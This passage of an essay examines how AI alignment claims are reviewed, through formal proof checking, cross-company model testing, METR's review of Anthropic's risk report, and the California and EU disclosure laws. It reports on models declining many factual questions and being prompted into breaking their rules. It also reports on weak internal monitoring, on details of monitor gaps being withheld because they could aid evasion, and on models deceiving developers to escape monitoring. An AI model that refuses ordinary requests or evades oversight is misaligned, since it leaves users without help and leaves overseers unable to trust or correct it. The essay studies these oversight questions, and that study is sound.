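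A computer can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means the same as the original problem. Johan Commelin, who directs a leading project on formal mathematics, suspected that some of the formal versions proved statements weaker than the originals. The risk is small when the formal statement is short. For one of the most important results, about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function. Others have repeated the check.

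Formal checking can also find mistakes that remain after ordinary publication. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers that specialists had been able to read for years. Until recently such checks required long and tedious work by experts, but in September 2026 AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the same job took 30 hours.

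An author with an alignment theorem can therefore check its proof thoroughly without showing it to anyone, which is a new argument for keeping theorems private until they are ready. Other people still have to judge whether the theorem's conditions are realistic. That is harder than settling Commelin's worry, because a real AI system has no nine-line definition to compare them with.

#### More papers than readers

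The remaining proofs needed more human readers than were available. The titles and abstracts alone ran to about 40 pages, and Huxiu reports that nobody, including OpenAI's own researchers, had read all the manuscripts. Brendan Hassett of Brown University skimmed a paper on the problem he knew best and could not make sense of it. He said he would not have spent more time on it if a person had written it. Mihalis Dafermos of Princeton could not point to a specific mistake in the papers from his field, but found them too vague to count as proofs. Mathematicians generally expected understanding the whole collection to take years.

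The three withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, but this is a poor estimate of the share with errors, because it depends mostly on how much had been checked in one day. Ursula Martin of Oxford complained that OpenAI had given mathematicians a messy draft and expected them to tidy it up. Authors have traditionally done that work themselves, giving talks and answering questions until others understood the proof.

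AI companies could soon produce alignment proposals in similar numbers. If they published all of them, most might get less attention than a single paper gets from three trusted colleagues. The honesty method would be more likely to get careful review if the researcher published it by itself and clearly explained its most doubtful assumption.

### Reviewers chosen by the company

Companies can let selected outsiders examine their systems without publishing everything about them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

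Each company found strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with dangerous requests, such as planning attacks. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions when two sets conflicted, but somewhat easier to prompt into breaking their rules than OpenAI's own reasoning models. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions in one test, so they gave few false answers. OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

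As in the competition that produced AES, the reviewers were rivals who had a motive to find faults and tested in different ways, so they were less likely than colleagues to share a blind spot. The arrangement also shows that competing companies can exchange some evidence about safety, despite the social and legal obstacles that Cotra describes. But both companies tested models that were already on sale, and neither had to show the other how it had trained its models. Each also knew its own models better than the other's, which makes direct comparisons unreliable. Under the same arrangement, a rival could test whether a model trained with the honesty method lies, but could not find out why it lies.

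#### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of a report that Anthropic had published. Anthropic argued in the report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR reviewed the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings and had access to some evidence that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

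METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It based this mainly on its view that the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

That last admission limits how much METR's agreement can reassure anyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk is high, and that METR would agree with Anthropic 95% of the time if the risk were low and 80% of the time if it were high. METR's agreement should then lower the reader's estimate only to about 27%. METR's reasons are more useful than its verdict, because readers can learn from them that the conclusion may stop holding as models become more capable.

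After seeing examples that Anthropic had removed from the public report, METR concluded that the company's monitoring of its models, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had sound reasons for removing the examples, since describing what monitors miss could help people or models evade them. But the omission also made the company look better, and outsiders can't judge which consideration weighed more.

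Readers have to trust METR about what the examples showed and how much weaker the monitoring was. They also have to trust that METR saw representative evidence, which METR itself may not be able to confirm. People who read the Skipjack panel's opinion in 1993 had to trust the panel in the same way. That panel gave too favourable an impression of the cipher's safety margin, whereas METR used its access to correct a favourable impression.

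A reviewer's opinion is also worth more if the company can remove specific secrets but has no other say over it, and if the reviewer can at least say that something is missing. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. They may have removed nothing important, but a reader can't be sure.

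### Models that outsiders cannot test

METR could examine evidence that others could not, but most researchers have to work with the models that companies release. The 722 manuscripts came from a model that OpenAI had not released. Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and with summaries of the model's attempts, which Leech and colleagues say OpenAI wrongly called reasoning traces. Outsiders can check the proofs without any of this, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it, but they can't check claims about how the model behaves, such as how often it fails or what it tries first.

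Most claims about alignment can be checked only by people with access to the model. If OpenAI had not reported the failures of its long-running model, nobody outside could have found them, since only a limited group inside the company was using it. An outside critic might propose a remedy but could not test it on that model. Public review of alignment proposals therefore tends to lag behind the systems for which those proposals matter most.

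The researcher with the honesty method could try it on a large open model such as Kimi K3, if she could find enough computing power to train the model. Otherwise she would have to offer the method to a company, which could lead to a dispute over where the company's later ideas came from. One such dispute concerns the equations of fluid flow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had a result on these equations, and Buckmaster said that news of it had reached OpenAI before the company produced its own proof by a similar method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American that the company had not used their prompts or proofs. Outsiders can't easily settle these disputes, because it is very hard to trace where an AI system's ideas came from.

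If the researcher described her method to a company and the company later announced something similar, she might never learn whether it had discovered the idea independently. A published hash of her paper would show that she had the idea first, but not that the company took it from her. Because of this uncertainty, the case also could not be used to measure independent rediscovery.

### What the law requires

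California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required some disclosure from AI companies since January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, which only the largest training runs reach. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

Under SB 53, these developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, and report serious incidents within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer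 to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The public can't obtain the incident reports or internal-use summaries through an ordinary records request.

The law allows a company to redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. This makes it slightly easier for outsiders to tell whether a company withheld material for safety or for commercial advantage, because a company that relies on trade secrecy may have to say so. If both reasons apply, the company could still cite safety.

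The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more access than the public. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to publish a summary of their training data. They must also document their training methods and the reasons for their main design choices, among other technical details, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, agree to send the AI Office detailed safety reports and, where necessary, to publish summaries, which can leave out sensitive commercial information. Officials who receive trade secrets must keep them confidential. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models in August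 2026.

Neither law requires a company to publish an alignment method in enough detail for others to repeat it. If a large company trained its next model with the honesty method, California's law would require it to explain how it had assessed the model's catastrophic risks. The company could leave out the training recipe as a trade secret, and the checker's known weaknesses on the grounds that disclosing them would endanger public safety. The AI Office could ask for the recipe, but its staff would review it in confidence, and the outside researchers most likely to notice a mistaken assumption might never see it.
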